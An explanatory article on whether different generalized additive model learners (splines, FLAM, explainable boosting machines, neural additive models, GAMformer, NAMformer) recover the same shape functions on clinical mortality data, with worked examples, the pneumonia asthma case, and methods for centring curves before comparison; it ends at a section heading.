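# Do different generalized additive model learners recover the same shape functions on clinical data?

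## Additive risk models and what it means to recover a curve

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate functions, one for each input variable. In medicine the outcome is often a yes-or-no event such as death in hospital, and the inputs are variables such as age, blood pressure and existing diagnoses. Each function depends on a single variable, so you can plot it as a curve and see how the predicted risk changes with that variable. These curves are called the model's shape functions.

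*Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced the class as an extension of ordinary regression that allows flexible curves instead of only straight lines or other fixed forms. Another flexible method is to predict a patient's outcome by averaging over similar patients. This works with one variable, but with ten, hardly any two patients are similar. Additive models avoid this problem by smoothing along one variable at a time.

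Hastie and Tibshirani fitted their curves with scatterplot smoothers. Later researchers fitted the same kind of model with boosted decision trees and neural networks, and *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) used a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. A learner is an algorithm that fits a GAM to data. Every learner returns an intercept and a set of curves. Several learners predict about equally well on clinical data, but they may still return different curves.

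### The formula and its scale

A GAM with p input variables has the form

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome and x₁ to xₚ are the patient's values. E[y | x] is the expected outcome given those values, which for a yes-or-no event is its probability. The f's are the shape functions, and β₀ is the intercept, which is the same for every patient. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the contributions add up. For a continuous outcome, g can leave the number unchanged. Risk models usually use the logit, log(p/(1−p)), where p now means the probability of the event and the result is the log-odds. With this link, if every shape function is a straight line, the model is logistic regression.

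Hastie and Tibshirani give two reasons for adding curves on the log-odds scale instead of adding probabilities directly. First, a sum of curves can fall below 0 or above 1, so it may not be a valid probability, but log-odds can take any value. Second, a population's general level of risk enters the log-odds only as an added constant. This is useful in medicine because a doctor often knows that level already and wants to find out what raises or lowers risk.

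Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −1 to 27%, −2 to 12% and −3 to about 5%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by about 2.7.

### One patient's risk, worked by hand

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted an additive model with a few interaction terms to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died. Its age curve is −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Suppose a smaller model has that curve, two invented ones, and an intercept of −2.10, roughly the log-odds of a 10.86% risk. The curve for diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two usual readings) is −0.10 in the normal range and +0.60 at a reading of 45. The curve for cancer has only two points, −0.05 for patients without cancer and +0.50 for patients with it.

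Now take an 82-year-old with a diastolic pressure of 45 and cancer.

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | – | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Age | 82 | +0.20 | −1.90 |
| Diastolic pressure | 45 | +0.60 | −1.30 |
| Cancer | yes | +0.50 | −0.80 |

Converting the total back into a probability gives 1/(1 + e^0.80) = 0.31, so the model predicts a 31% risk of death for this patient.

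The same patient without cancer has a total of −1.35, or a risk of 21%. For a 45-year-old with normal blood pressure, cancer raises the risk from 7% to 12%. The cancer term therefore adds about ten percentage points to the first patient's risk and five to the second's, although it multiplies the odds by 1.73 in both cases. A given vertical distance on a shape function always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the change in percentage points depends on the patient's other characteristics.

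The table also shows how two models can make the same prediction but explain it differently. A second model might assign +0.45 to this patient's age and +0.25 to the cancer. The total would still be −0.80 and the risk 31%, but a reader of the second model would conclude that age matters more than cancer. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe how the same thing can happen across a whole dataset when the variables depend on one another, so that models with the same predictive performance give very different explanations.

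### Why people read the curves: the asthma example

The best-known argument for reading a risk model before using it comes from an earlier project on pneumonia. In the mid-1990s a group of institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

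A less accurate system trained on the same data produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The modellers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the project. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so asthmatic patients with pneumonia had probably gone straight into hospital. Caruana and colleagues add that these patients usually went directly to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

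The project dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The modellers knew how to repair the networks for asthma, but they worried about patterns nobody had found, such as a similar one for pregnant women.

When Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model about twenty years later, the asthma effect was visible again. The model also showed lower risks for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, which they suspect have the same origin. An expert can delete or redraw such a term without changing the others. The curves also exposed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve, for example, had a flat stretch because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Normal rates were recorded as zero.

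None of this reduced accuracy. On the test patients, the purely additive model had an AUC of 0.854 and the version with interactions had 0.857. Random forests, a standard black-box method, had an AUC of 0.846, and logistic regression had 0.843.

But the safety argument holds only if the problem shows up in the curves. An equally accurate learner might have fitted a nearly flat asthma curve and attributed the effect to correlated variables. A doctor checking that model would have seen nothing to correct, and its predictions for asthmatic patients could have been almost as misleading.

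### Agreement, recovery and causation

The asthma curve described the data correctly but would have been dangerous as a guide to treatment. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who need to know which patients die, but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Whether a curve is right depends on what it is supposed to match, and people easily confuse three candidates.

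Two learners **agree** if they fit nearly the same curve to data from the same patients. Checking this requires only the fitted models, so it is possible on any dataset.

**Recovery** is how closely a learner's curves match those of the additive target, the additive function that would predict best with unlimited data from the same population. For real patients, the target is unknown. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) therefore kept the input variables of real datasets but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones generated from a GAM with known curves. They could then measure how far each learner's curves were from the known ones.

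Two learners can agree on a curve without recovering the true one. In one of these tests, the known curve for systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) was smooth, but two learners built on boosted trees both drew an abrupt jump at 225. Someone who saw only those two models would have taken the jump for a confirmed finding, though it more likely came from a bias the two algorithms share. Disagreement is better evidence, because if two learners differ by more than the noise of refitting, they can't both have recovered the same curve.

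**Causation** concerns whether the curve shows what would happen if someone intervened. Asthma is the clearest example. The rule system, the logistic regression and the later additive model all associated asthma with lower risk, and as far as anyone can tell, that association was real in the population. More data of the same kind would only have made the dip more certain. Even a learner that recovered the curve perfectly would show this dip, which is not the effect of having asthma.

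Caruana and colleagues warn against causal readings of their own curves for a related reason. If they added or removed variables and retrained the model, the curves for any correlated variables would change. They saw a jump in risk in patients' late sixties and could not say whether it reflected retirement and a change of insurance, an unmeasured variable or overfitting.

### The additive target belongs to a population

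The target needs a more careful definition, because it is easy to take it for a law of physiology. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, supplies one. Let f(x) be the true average outcome for patients with values x, whatever shape it has. The closest additive approximation is the function

f\*(x) = μ + f₁\*(x₁) + … + fₚ\*(xₚ)

that makes the expected squared error E[(f(X) − f\*(X))²] as small as possible, where μ is the overall mean and each f\* curve averages zero over the population. If the truth is additive, f\* equals the truth. If it isn't, f\* still exists, as the best that any sum of single-variable curves can do.

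Stone's definition uses squared error, which suits a continuous outcome. For risks on the log-odds scale, Hastie and Tibshirani cite a later proof by Stone that, under mild conditions, there is again exactly one best additive approximation. Closeness is measured there by expected log-likelihood (how probable the model makes the outcomes of future patients).

The expectation E averages over the patients in the population, so common combinations of values count more than rare ones. Suppose that being over 80 and having cancer together raise a severity score by 10 points, but neither has any effect alone. No additive model can reproduce this interaction. If age and cancer are independent, the age curve in the best additive approximation rises at 80 by 10 points times the share of patients with cancer. The correct age curve therefore has a step of 1 point in a hospital where 10% of patients have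 cancer and 5 points in a cancer centre where half do, even though the biology is the same in both.

The target can also describe individuals poorly. If 20% of the patients in the first hospital are over 80, the approximation gives an old patient with cancer 2.8 points instead of 10, and an old patient without cancer 0.8 points instead of none. Caruana and colleagues found such an interaction in the pneumonia records, where risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but is highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer. A single age curve has to average over the two groups.

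Two learners trained on data from different hospitals may produce different curves that are both correct. A fair comparison therefore trains every learner on the same patients and variables.

Only the sum of the curves is necessarily unique. Hastie and Tibshirani point out that when the variables depend on one another, more than one set of curves may add up to the same fitted surface. Exact dependence of that kind is unusual in patient records, but near-dependence (concurvity) is common, and then the data provide little evidence about which set of curves is right.

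### The clinical datasets

Chang and colleagues compared learners on ten datasets, four of which are large collections of patients with death as the outcome.

- **MIMIC-II** is a public database of intensive-care patients. The version they used has 24,508 patients and 17 variables, among them age, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and a measure of lung function. About 12% of the patients died.
- **MIMIC-III**, also from intensive care, has 27,348 patients and a much longer list of 57 variables. Just under 10% died.
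- **Pneumonia** is the dataset of the asthma example, with 14,199 patients, 46 variables and 1,542 deaths. Chang and colleagues did not run this analysis themselves; the team that held the data ran their code for them.
- **SUPPORT2** has 9,105 patients and 29 variables. The outcome is death in hospital, and at 26% it is far more common than in the other three.

The number of deaths matters as much as the number of patients for recovering the fine detail of a curve. All four have roughly 1,500 to 3,000 deaths, from which the learner has to estimate the curve for every variable over its whole range.

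### The short answer

Different learners do not reliably recover the same shape functions on clinical data, even when they are almost equally accurate. They tend to agree on broad trends, such as risk rising with age, and to differ on sudden jumps, on values that few patients have, and on how an effect is divided between correlated variables. A trend that several different kinds of learner recover is probably in the data, but the asthma curve shows that a pattern can be in the data without being a sound basis for treatment decisions.

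## How each learner fits its curves, and what it prefers

When several sets of curves fit the patient records about equally well, each algorithm returns one of them. Its tendency to return some kinds of curves rather than others is its inductive bias. Analysts rarely choose this bias deliberately when they pick a learner. It depends on how the algorithm represents a curve, the penalties it applies and the order in which it updates the variables.

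### Spline models

A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, usually cubic ones, that join at points called knots. The software writes the curve for one variable as a weighted sum of K fixed functions, the basis functions:

f(x) = β₁b₁(x) + β₂b₂(x) + … + β_K b_K(x)

The analyst fixes the b's in advance, and the data determine the weights β. With enough basis functions the curve could follow every accident in the data. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty for bending and minimises

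lack of fit + Σⱼ λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

Lack of fit is the squared error for a continuous outcome, or minus the log-likelihood for a yes-or-no outcome. The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on bending. Because f is a weighted sum of basis functions, the integral equals βᵀPβ for a matrix P that depends only on those functions. The software can calculate P before fitting, as *A Bayesian modelling framework to quantify multiple sources of spatial variation* (2022) explains. As λ grows towards infinity, the curve approaches a straight line, which has zero penalty because it doesn't bend.

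The penalty is larger for sudden changes, so a spline tends to fit a jump as a gradual change. Suppose that risk rises by some amount over a stretch of blood pressure values and is level on both sides. If the same rise happens over half the distance, f″ becomes four times as large and its square sixteen times as large. The stretch is half as long, so the penalty is eight times as large.

Software usually chooses λ from the data. Chang and colleagues allowed up to 50 knots per variable and used generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error on patients left out of the fit. Another common criterion is restricted maximum likelihood. The two criteria can pick different values of λ, so two spline packages can return curves of different smoothness for the same patients.

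Backfitting, the classic way to fit the curves, starts with every curve at zero. For the first variable, it subtracts the intercept and all the other curves from each patient's outcome and smooths the remainder against that variable. It centres the new curve, then does the same for the next variable, and keeps cycling until a full pass hardly changes the curves. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it refits each curve from scratch on every pass, so later passes can correct a poor early estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, backfitting runs inside a second loop that converts the outcomes to the log-odds scale and reweights the patients.

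*Fast stable direct fitting and smoothness selection for Generalized Additive Models* (2007) presents a method that fits the whole model directly instead of by backfitting. With the same basis functions and the same λ, both methods minimise the same quantity, so the order of the variables should not affect the final curves unless the variables depend on one another so strongly that the minimum is not unique.

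When several curves fit the data about equally well, a spline model selects the one that bends least. Across a range with few patients, it smoothly connects the better-supported parts of the curve on either side. The bending penalty never removes a variable, because it does not apply to a straight slope.

### The fused lasso additive model

Petersen, Witten and Simon (2014), in *Fused Lasso Additive Model*, wanted curves with clear change points, which splines do not provide. Their model (FLAM) has no basis functions. It gives curve j a level θⱼᵢ for every patient i, and it minimises

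½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ₀ − Σⱼ θⱼᵢ)² + αλ Σⱼ Vⱼ + (1 − α)λ Σⱼ ‖θⱼ‖

The first term is the squared error, with θ₀ as the intercept. Vⱼ is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring levels when the patients are sorted by variable j, which is the curve's total rise and fall. The norm ‖θⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the curve's squared levels, and it measures the curve's overall size. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how the penalty is divided between Vⱼ and ‖θⱼ‖. For a yes-or-no outcome, the log-likelihood replaces the squared error.

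A single jump of 0.6 and a climb of 0.6 in a hundred small steps each add 0.6 to Vⱼ. Unlike the spline penalty, this one does not penalize abrupt changes more than gradual ones. It also sets small differences to exactly zero if they hardly improve the fit, which produces long flat stretches.

The penalty for a dip or bump is double that for a single step of the same size, because the curve changes level and then changes back. If the average outcome of m patients lies d below that of the neighbours on both sides, and the neighbours' levels are held fixed, minimising the formula gives a dip of depth d − 2αλ/m. With αλ = 5 and d = 0.5, a group of 40 patients gets a dip of 0.25, half its real depth, and a group of 20 or fewer gets no dip.

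The fitting procedure resembles backfitting. For each variable in turn, it calculates the residuals (the part of the outcome that the rest of the model does not explain), finds the best flat-stepped curve for them and centres it. It then multiplies the curve by 1 − (1 − α)λ/‖θⱼ‖, or by zero if that number is negative. A variable therefore drops out of the model if its curve's overall size, ‖θⱼ‖, is below (1 − α)λ. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and Petersen and colleagues show that the procedure reaches the global optimum. The result does not depend on a random seed.

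FLAM thus settles open questions in favour of few steps and, if α is below 1, few variables.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) also draws staircases, but it builds them from thousands of small corrections. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the values of each variable into bins with about the same number of patients in each.
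2. Take the first variable and grow a shallow decision tree on it. The tree splits the bins into two or three groups and gives each group the average residual of its patients.
3. Multiply these averages by a small learning rate and add them to the variable's curve.
4. Recalculate the residuals, go to the next variable and do the same. After the last variable, start again with the first.

No tree uses more than one variable, so all the trees for age add up to a curve for age alone.

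This example follows two rounds of boosting on six invented patients, one for each combination of three age bins and cancer status. The outcome is a severity score. Without cancer, the scores are 10 (under 60), 34 (60 to 79) and 70 (80 and over). With cancer, they are 34, 58 and 94. The intercept is the mean score, 50. Each tree makes one split, and the learning rate is 0.5, far higher than in practice.

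| After this step | Under 60 | 60–79 | 80 and over | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1, age tree | −8 | −8 | +16 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1, cancer tree | −8 | −8 | +16 | −6 | +6 |
| Round 2, age tree | −18 | −3 | +21 | −6 | +6 |
| Round 2, cancer tree | −18 | −3 | +21 | −9 | +9 |
| Many rounds | −28 | −4 | +32 | −12 | +12 |

At the start, the average residuals in the three age bins are −28, −4 and +32. A single split can go at age 60 or 80. Splitting at 80 removes more squared error (3,072 against 2,352), so the two younger bins share the average −16 and the oldest bin gets +32. The learner adds half of each value to the age curve. The remaining residuals average −12 without cancer and +12 with it, and the learner adds half of each to the cancer curve.

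In the second round, the age bins have average residuals of −20, +4 and +16. A split at 60 now works better, which gives the age curve its second step. The model predicts 80 for the oldest patient with cancer, whose score is 94, and further rounds close the gap.

When the outcome is death, the residual is the observed value (1 if the patient died, 0 if not) minus the predicted probability, and the trees add to the log-odds. Real EBMs also hold out some patients and stop training when predictions for those patients no longer improve, before the curves have fully converged.

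InterpretML, the open-source EBM package, uses a default learning rate of 0.015 for yes-or-no outcomes, according to its *Hyperparameters* documentation. Mueller and colleagues explain that the low rate keeps the order of the variables from affecting the final model. Otherwise, when variables are correlated, the first in the rotation could take most of a shared effect.

An EBM is usually an average of many such models. Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, describe two kinds of averaging. Outer bagging repeats the entire fit on random subsamples of the patients, while inner bagging fits several trees to subsamples at each boosting step. They used 25 outer bags and 25 inner bags for most of their models of pregnancy complications. The jumps in the curve fall at slightly different values in each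 subsample, so the averaged curve looks smoother than any one model's curve. The error bars on an EBM plot show how much the curves vary between outer bags.

Mathematical guarantees for this procedure are recent and conditional. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) analyses versions that average their trees, and proves that they converge to a fixed point and that their predictions are approximately normally distributed in large samples. The version that shrinks each variable's contribution in proportion to the number of variables converges without extra assumptions. The version without this shrinkage requires that the signals of different variables do not overlap in the long run, which the paper notes may be unrealistic. This assumption would seldom hold in patient records, where age, kidney function and blood pressure carry much of the same information.

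An EBM with pure rotation does not penalise jumps, so a step appears wherever the residuals support one. Because every variable gets a tree in every round, most end up with some effect. By default, a tree cannot separate a group of fewer than four patients, so where data are sparse, the most extreme values often share the level of their neighbours.

### The EBM default has changed

Many descriptions of EBMs, including the one above, no longer match the software's defaults. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, release 0.5.1 (8 February 2024) turned on greedy steps and smoothing by default, and both may change the curves.

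A maintainer gives the reasons in GitHub's *Some hyperparameter questions*. Pure rotation gives every variable the same number of trees, which tended to overfit some variables and underfit others. Some of the jaggedness of older EBM curves also seems to have come from overfitting late in training. The newer algorithm estimates how much each variable's next tree would improve the fit and uses most of its steps on the variables with the largest gains. It periodically sweeps through all the variables to refresh these estimates.

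InterpretML now lists a ratio of ten greedy steps to each step of a sweep. For the 17 variables of MIMIC-II, that is 170 greedy steps between sweeps. By default, the sweeps update the estimates without changing the curves. Smoothing adds 75 heavily regularised rounds at the start, which set the basic shape of each curve.

An EBM with today's defaults is therefore closer to greedy boosting than the EBM in the 2021 comparison by Chang and colleagues. Setting greedy_ratio to 0 restores the rotation. The package also adds pairwise interactions unless the user sets their number to 0. A comparison of EBM curves should report the version and these settings, because these alone may make two EBMs differ.

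### Greedy boosting

At each step, ordinary boosting tries every variable and keeps the tree that reduces the error most, instead of rotating through the variables. Chang and colleagues built a version of the EBM that works this way, EBM-BF ("best first"), to compare the two rules with everything else nearly equal. They also turned XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, into a GAM by limiting its trees to depth one. XGBoost's trees normally combine several variables, but a tree of depth one has a single split and so uses only one.

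For the six invented patients, for example, greedy boosting splits on age first because the best age split removes 3,072 units of squared error and the cancer split removes only 864. It splits on age again in the second step, when the best age split removes 1,200 units and the cancer split still removes 864. After two trees, the age curve has values of −18, −3 and +21, while the cancer curve is still zero. Boosting first splits on cancer in the third step, when the best age split would remove only 363 units.

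In this example the algorithm eventually fits the effect of cancer, because age and cancer are unrelated and fitting age cannot explain that effect. In clinical data, a strong variable may absorb part of a weaker one's effect before the algorithm fits the weaker one, or the algorithm may stop before reaching it. Chang and colleagues therefore expected EBM-BF to put most weight on a few strong variables and little or none on variables whose signal the strong ones can supply.

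The preference for few variables comes from choosing variables greedily and has little to do with trees. Chang and colleagues showed this with XGB-L2, a second version of XGBoost in which each tree can use only one randomly chosen variable. It uses the same kind of trees but spreads its weight over many variables, as an EBM with rotation does. All of these methods fit step functions, and none of them adds a penalty for jumps.

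### Neural additive models

A neural additive model (NAM) has a small neural network for each variable, which takes in one number and returns one number. The model adds up these outputs and a constant. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train all the networks together by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm calculates the error of the summed predictions for a batch of 1,024 patients and slightly adjusts the weights of all the networks to reduce it, so no variable is fitted before another.

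The result still depends on chance. The weights start at random values, and a neural network's error has many low points, so two runs on the same patients can end with different curves. Agarwal and colleagues train 20 models on different splits of the data and average them. They draw the individual curves as thin lines, which spread apart where the models disagree.

The smoothness of the curves depends mostly on the activation function, which each hidden unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. To test whether ReLU networks could fit jagged curves, Agarwal and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 100 evenly spaced values of x. They gave each value its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and used it to generate 100 yes-or-no outcomes. Fitting these data requires a curve that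 jumps up and down throughout. The ReLU networks were large enough to produce such a curve, but theirs was still fairly smooth after 10,000 passes through the data.

Their remedy is the exp-centred unit (ExU), which computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

where f is the activation function and w and b are learned. Because w sits in an exponent, a moderate weight produces a steep slope, and w = 4 already gives a slope of 55. Agarwal and colleagues combine this with a ReLU that stops rising at 1. Such a unit is zero up to the point b, climbs to 1 within 1/55 of a unit of x, and stays there. It amounts to a nearly vertical step, which training can place anywhere without disturbing the rest of the curve much. The ExU network fitted the jagged data far better.

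Both kinds of unit reached an AUC of about 0.829 on MIMIC-II, but the ExU curves were visibly jumpier. According to Zhang and colleagues, follow-up work suggests that standard ReLU units do better in practice. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) combines ExU units with smooth activation functions, so that the unit determines where the curve can change and the activation function determines how smoothly it changes.

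Further preferences come from the regularisation. Agarwal and colleagues minimise

average of [prediction error + λ₁ · (1/K) Σₖ fₖ(xₖ)²] + λ₂ · (penalty on the size of the weights)

for K variables. The term with λ₁ keeps a curve near zero unless the data give a reason to move it. They also use dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training and smooths out the jaggedness of ExU curves. Feature dropout goes further and switches off whole networks at random. The model then can't rely on one variable alone, which encourages it to spread an effect over correlated variables.

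A different training scheme can reverse that last preference. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) also trains one network per variable, all at the same time. It then ranks the curves by how much they vary across patients and adds them back one at a time, starting from a model with only an intercept. It keeps the smallest set of variables whose error on held-out patients is within a chosen tolerance of the best, so it is likely to drop a weak variable.

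### GAMformer

All the learners so far fit their curves by repeated adjustment to one dataset. GAMformer, which Mueller and colleagues revised in February 2026, makes no adjustments to a new dataset at all. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and its 50.8 million parameters stay fixed after pretraining. The user hands it a table of patients with their outcomes, and a single pass through the network returns the curves:

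1. GAMformer divides each variable into 64 bins at the quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of patients. A patient's value becomes a one-hot code, a row of 64 zeros and ones with a single one that marks the bin.
2. A small network turns each code into a list of 512 numbers and adds information about whether the patient died.
3. Twelve layers of attention follow. Attention is an operation that updates each list of numbers using the others. The layers alternate between attention across the variables of one patient and attention across all patients for one variable.
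4. For each variable, GAMformer averages the lists of the patients who died, and separately those of the survivors.
5. A decoder, a small network that all variables share, converts these averages into 64 levels per variable. These levels are the shape function.

GAMformer produces an ordinary GAM. On MIMIC-II, each of its bins would hold about 380 patients, so it can't show any differences among the 380 patients with the highest blood pressure. The current EBM default allows up to 1,024 bins, which would put about 24 patients in each.

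GAMformer has no smoothness penalty, learning rate or stopping rule for the user to set. Its preferences come from its pretraining, which used only synthetic tables. Mueller and colleagues generated over 100 million of these tables, each with 500 rows. They generated 96% of them from random causal graphs, networks in which each variable is a function of its causes plus noise. They picked some of the variables as inputs and one as the outcome, so an input could be a cause or a consequence of the outcome. The other 4% came from Gaussian processes, which generate random smooth functions.

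During pretraining, GAMformer estimated curves from some rows of a synthetic table and used them to predict the outcomes in the remaining rows. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce the prediction error, but never compared the curves with the functions that had generated the table. If two ways of dividing an effect between variables predict equally well, this training does not directly favour the true one. GAMformer returns the kind of curves that predicted well on similar synthetic tables.

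One visible consequence is smoother curves. In a test where the true relationship was known, Mueller and colleagues drew three variables at random and set the outcome to 1 whenever x₃ was larger than x₁, so x₂ had no influence. GAMformer and the EBM both separated the test cases perfectly and found the right slopes, but GAMformer's curves were noticeably smoother. Mueller and colleagues suspect that a bias from pretraining is the cause. GAMformer's binned format can still represent jumps, which is why they chose it over the output of a neural network.

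A clinical dataset also differs considerably from the pretraining tables. GAMformer's accuracy improves with more patients up to about 1,000, twice the size of a synthetic table, while the EBM makes better use of larger samples. The paper gives inconsistent numbers of variables, one to ten per table in its training details and 100 in another passage. If the lower figure is right, MIMIC-III's 57 variables are far more than any pretraining table had. The way GAMformer spreads categories over the 64 bins also affects some of its curves.

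### NAMformer, a transformer for marginal effects

Another transformer has a similar name but works quite differently. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, present NAMformer, which has no pretraining and learns from scratch on each dataset. Its formula is

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_J(x_J) + G(x₁, …, x_J)

The f's are small one-layer networks, one for each of the J variables, and G is a transformer that takes all the variables as input. Gradient descent trains every part at once. G can represent any interaction, so NAMformer as a whole is not a GAM, and its curves describe only part of each prediction.

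Because G could also explain the outcome by itself, leaving the curves meaningless, Thielmann and colleagues apply feature dropout to the f's and to G. Sometimes the dropout leaves only one curve active, and that curve must predict the outcome alone. This pushes fₖ towards the average outcome among patients with a given value of xₖ, which they call the marginal effect. They also prove a bound on the distance between fₖ and the marginal effect. In its simplest form, the bound is twice the model's expected loss, which is loose for an outcome as hard to predict as death.

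The marginal effect differs from the additive target when variables are correlated. If older patients have cancer more often, the average outcome at age 80 includes some of the harm from cancer. A marginal age curve therefore rises more steeply than the age curve of a GAM that also includes cancer as a variable. Even if NAMformer estimated its marginal curves perfectly, they could still differ from the curves of a perfectly estimated GAM.

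Thielmann and colleagues tested recovery on simulated data built from known curves plus the product of all the variables, which is a strong interaction. With nine variables, NAMformer's curves reached an average R² of 0.76 to 0.83 against the true ones, depending on how it encoded the inputs (an R² of 1 is perfect). The NAM reached 0.51, the EBM 0.33 and a spline GAM 0.30. With three variables the gap was much smaller. NAMformer reached 0.81 to 0.87, and the EBM and the spline GAM both reached 0.80. The simulation suits NAMformer because, of these four models, only NAMformer has a term that can capture the interaction.

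### The learners side by side

| Learner | Form of each curve | Fitting order | Preference when the data leave a choice open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline GAM | Smooth, from cubic pieces | One curve at a time until stable, or all together | As little bending as possible; straight trends are free |
| FLAM | A few flat steps | One curve at a time, to the global optimum | Few steps and few variables; small dips disappear |
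| EBM with rotation | Fine staircase, averaged over bags | Every variable in turn, in tiny steps | Jumps at no extra cost; some effect for most variables |
| EBM with current defaults | Fine staircase with a smoother start | Mostly the variable with the largest gain | Smoother than before; more steps for strong variables |
| EBM-BF and XGBoost with depth-one trees | Staircase | The best variable at each step | Few variables; jumps at no extra cost |
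| NAM with ReLU units | Continuous and mostly smooth | All networks together | Smooth curves; varies with the random start |
| NAM with ExU units | Continuous, with steep jumps | All networks together | Jumpy curves unless regularisation is strong |
| GAMformer | 64 levels per variable | No fitting, a single pass | Whatever predicted well on synthetic tables; fairly smooth |
| NAMformer | Output of a one-layer network, plus a separate interaction term | All parts together | The average outcome at each value of a variable |

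## Making two sets of curves comparable and measuring the difference

Two learners' curves can look different simply because the software packages put zero at different heights, or look alike simply because a plotting program stretched one of them to fill its panel. A fair comparison first removes these artefacts, then measures the remaining difference in log-odds and checks whether it is larger than the change in a single learner's curve from one fit to the next.

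### Fitting the learners on equal terms

All learners need the same patients, variables and outcome. They also need to handle missing values and categories the same way, since how a category is coded can by itself change its curve.

It is easy to overlook that two models predict different outcomes. In *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) fitted an EBM to the records of 363,398 patients. Because follow-up times varied, they gave patients several rows each, one per point in time, and the EBM estimated the risk of developing heart failure at that point. Its age curve rises from −0.5 to above 1.3. These values are log-odds for a single point in time, so the curve cannot be plotted on the same axis as one for five-year risk, even if both models were fitted to data from the same patients.

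Chang and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test patients, and repeated this five times. They tuned each algorithm separately, because settings that suit one may work poorly for another. If all learners use the same splits, an unusually difficult set of test patients affects every learner, so you can compare their accuracy split by split.

Two models should have similar accuracy before anyone tries to interpret the differences between their curves. On MIMIC-II, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.793 and the EBM had 0.834. Their curves differ at least partly because straight lines do not fit these patients well.

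Two models can have the same AUC without being equally good, because the AUC depends only on how they rank the patients. If you double every curve in a model, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, although all the effects are now twice as large. The log loss does change, because it is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, compared an ordinary NAM with a Bayesian version on HiRID, an intensive-care database. The AUCs were close, at 0.896 and 0.901, but the log losses were 0.228 and 0.174.

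### Centring every curve over the same patients

The data determine only the sum of the curves, so the height of each one is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues write this for two variables as

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + Δ] + [f₂(x₂) − Δ]

for any constant Δ. In the first worked example, adding 0.30 to the whole age curve and subtracting it from the whole cancer curve would swap the 82-year-old's contributions of +0.20 and +0.50, but leave every patient's total unchanged. Bouchiat and colleagues note that the networks of a NAM can drift up or down in this way during training.

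Centring removes the ambiguity. For each variable j, subtract the curve's average over the n patients and add that average to the intercept:

f̃ⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) − mⱼ, where mⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ)

β̃₀ = β₀ + Σⱼ mⱼ

Suppose one package assigns an effect of 0 to patients without cancer and +0.55 to patients with it, and one patient in eleven has cancer. The average effect across patients is 0.05, so the centred values are −0.05 and +0.50. A package that assigned −0.55 and 0 would have the same centred values.

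The average subtracted to centre a curve has to be taken over patients, not along the horizontal axis. For example, a blood pressure curve might be 0 for 95% of patients and 0.60 for the other 5%, whose extreme values take up a third of the axis. Its average is 0.03 over patients and 0.20 along the axis, so centring the same curve in these two ways would produce a difference of 0.17 at every blood pressure. Recentring all curves on the same training patients is therefore safest, even if the packages have already centred them.

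Centring only removes constants. It does not stop parts of a curve's shape from moving between dependent variables.

### Purification: moving one-variable effects out of pairwise terms

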